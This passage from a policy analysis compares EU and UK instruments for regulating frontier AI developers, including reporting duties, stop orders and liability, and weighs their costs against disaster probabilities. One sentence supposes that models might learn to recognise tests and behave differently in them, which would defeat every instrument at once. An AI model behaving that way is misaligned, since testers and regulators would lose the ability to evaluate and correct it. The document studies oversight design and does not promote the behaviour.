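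The argument for relying on sector regulators is weakest before a model is in use. The July break-ins happened during testing, so no hospital or bank regulator could have supervised them. The British government admitted in 2021 that relying on separate regulators could produce contradictory rules and overlapping responsibilities. The European Commission argued at the time that voluntary principles also leave nobody with the power to check whether companies follow them. AISI now does some checking, but only with the developer's permission.

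Much of the remaining disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose a rule costs €500 million a year, and its only benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that would cost €200 billion. It pays for itself if it cuts the annual probability by 0.25 percentage points:

€500 million ÷ €200 billion = 0.0025

An analyst who estimates the annual risk at one in 10,000 will reject the rule even if it works perfectly, while one who estimates it at one in 50 will accept it even if it removes only an eighth of the risk. A narrower duty that cost €20 million would need to reduce the risk by only 0.01 percentage points to justify its cost. The case for light regulation is therefore much stronger against licensing all models than against requiring a few rich companies to report incidents and give testers access.

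### How much has anyone measured?

Very little of this debate rests on measured effects of policy. The study of delayed releases counted actual delays, but its researchers had to judge what caused them. AISI's measurements of model behaviour show that a problem exists, but not which law would reduce it. The clearest observed effects come from data protection, where action by the Italian and Irish regulators led OpenAI and X to change their practices.

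The cost figures come from models whose results can change sixfold depending on their assumptions. Almost all the work on the benefits of frontier rules consists of arguments, often good ones, by analogy with aviation, medicines or banking. Nobody has shown that the AI Act has prevented an incident, or that the UK has had more incidents without such a law.

Better evidence will take years to gather. In 2021 the Commission planned to evaluate the AI Act five years after it began to apply. Even then, researchers will have only one company to compare with the others, because Meta alone among the five best-resourced frontier developers has rejected the Code's safety chapter. They could learn more from individual cases, for example by checking whether developers strengthened their safeguards after particular requests from the AI Office.

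### The instruments side by side

The table describes the position in early December 2026. The date for the Cloud and AI Development Act is the adoption target reported by Mondaq.

| Instrument | Legal basis today | New law needed? | Enforcer | Time to take effect | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties on developers | EU: AI Act. UK: none | UK only | AI Office; a new UK regulator | EU: in force. UK: 2028 at the earliest | Models on the market | Under the EU Code, developers set their own risk limits |
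| Compulsory evaluation | EU: Article 92. UK: none | UK only | AI Office; undecided in UK | EU: available now. UK: as above | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Few qualified testers |
| Incident reporting | EU: Article 55 and Code. UK: sector rules | UK, for developers | AI Office; UK sector regulators | EU: in force. UK: needs a law or contract terms | Serious incidents | Misses most near misses |
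| Stop order | EU: Article 93. UK: Civil Contingencies Act | UK, to require preparation | Commission; UK ministers | EU: probably months, unless interim. UK: days in an emergency | Hosted models whose operators obey | Cannot recall downloaded copies |
| UK cyber security rules | 2018 regulations | Yes, the current Bill | Twelve regulators | After Royal Assent and further regulations | Suppliers that essential services need | Covers only cyber and operational failures |
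| Purchasing conditions | EU and UK procurement law | No | Each public buyer | Weeks | Products that public bodies buy | Small share of developers' revenue |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | None yet | Yes | Governments and public buyers | Adoption due late 2027 | Cloud services and AI for public bodies | Does not reward safety |
| Computing oversight | EU: energy reports. UK: none yet | Yes | Undecided | Years | Sites in Europe | Most training happens elsewhere |
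| Export controls | EU and UK export law | No | National licensing authorities | In force | Chipmaking equipment | Cannot single out a careless developer |
| Liability | EU: new directive. UK: 1987 Act and negligence | UK, to cover most software | Courts | EU: products sold after 8 December 2026 | Harm to people who can prove it | Developer may be unable to pay |
| Platform and data protection law | EU and UK statutes | No | Commission, Ofcom, data protection authorities | In force | Online services, personal data | Little control over dangerous abilities |
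| International agreement | Council of Europe convention | Ratification | Each government | Late 2027 for the G20 compact | Countries that join | Few specific duties |

A government that wants quick results would start with purchasing conditions. Few of the instruments in the table clearly apply to unreleased models. The instruments also depend on each other more than the separate rows suggest.

### Which instruments depend on others?

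To stop a dangerous model, officials must first hear about the danger, then confirm it, then give an order that the company obeys. Suppose they have a 30% chance of hearing in time, a 60% chance of confirming the danger if they do, and a 90% chance that the company obeys:

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 16%

Making obedience certain would raise the total only to 18%, whereas doubling the chance of hearing in time through better reporting would raise it to 32%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a kill switch adds little while nobody has to report anything that might lead ministers to use it.

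Overlapping channels help at the stage most likely to fail, which is getting word to officials in time. If a whistleblower gave officials a separate 20% chance of hearing in time, their overall chance would rise from 30% to 44%, provided the two channels failed independently. Both might fail at once in a small company where everyone fears dismissal.

Several instruments also rely on the same few testers. The AI Office needs them to prove a breach, a hospital needs their results to set a sensible condition of purchase, an insurer needs them to set a premium, and a court might need one as an expert witness. More money for testers would strengthen four or five of the instruments in the table. Analysts who compare instruments one at a time tend to miss this. These instruments could also all fail together if models learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

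Legal duties also support each other. A breach of the AI Act can strengthen a victim's lawsuit, and computing records can reveal that a developer failed to notify the Commission about a large model. Other instruments depend less on such support. A data protection authority can act on a company's use of personal data without knowing what the model can do, and the Dutch government can refuse an export licence without testing any model.

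The business committee of MPs seems to have had this dependence in mind when it proposed five approaches to be used together. Putting all five in place will take years, so the order matters. Ministers could hire more testers and put reporting clauses into contracts now, because neither needs an Act. They have less reason to leave the power to stop a model until last, since passing a law takes longer than writing a contract and evaluators may find something dangerous in the meantime.
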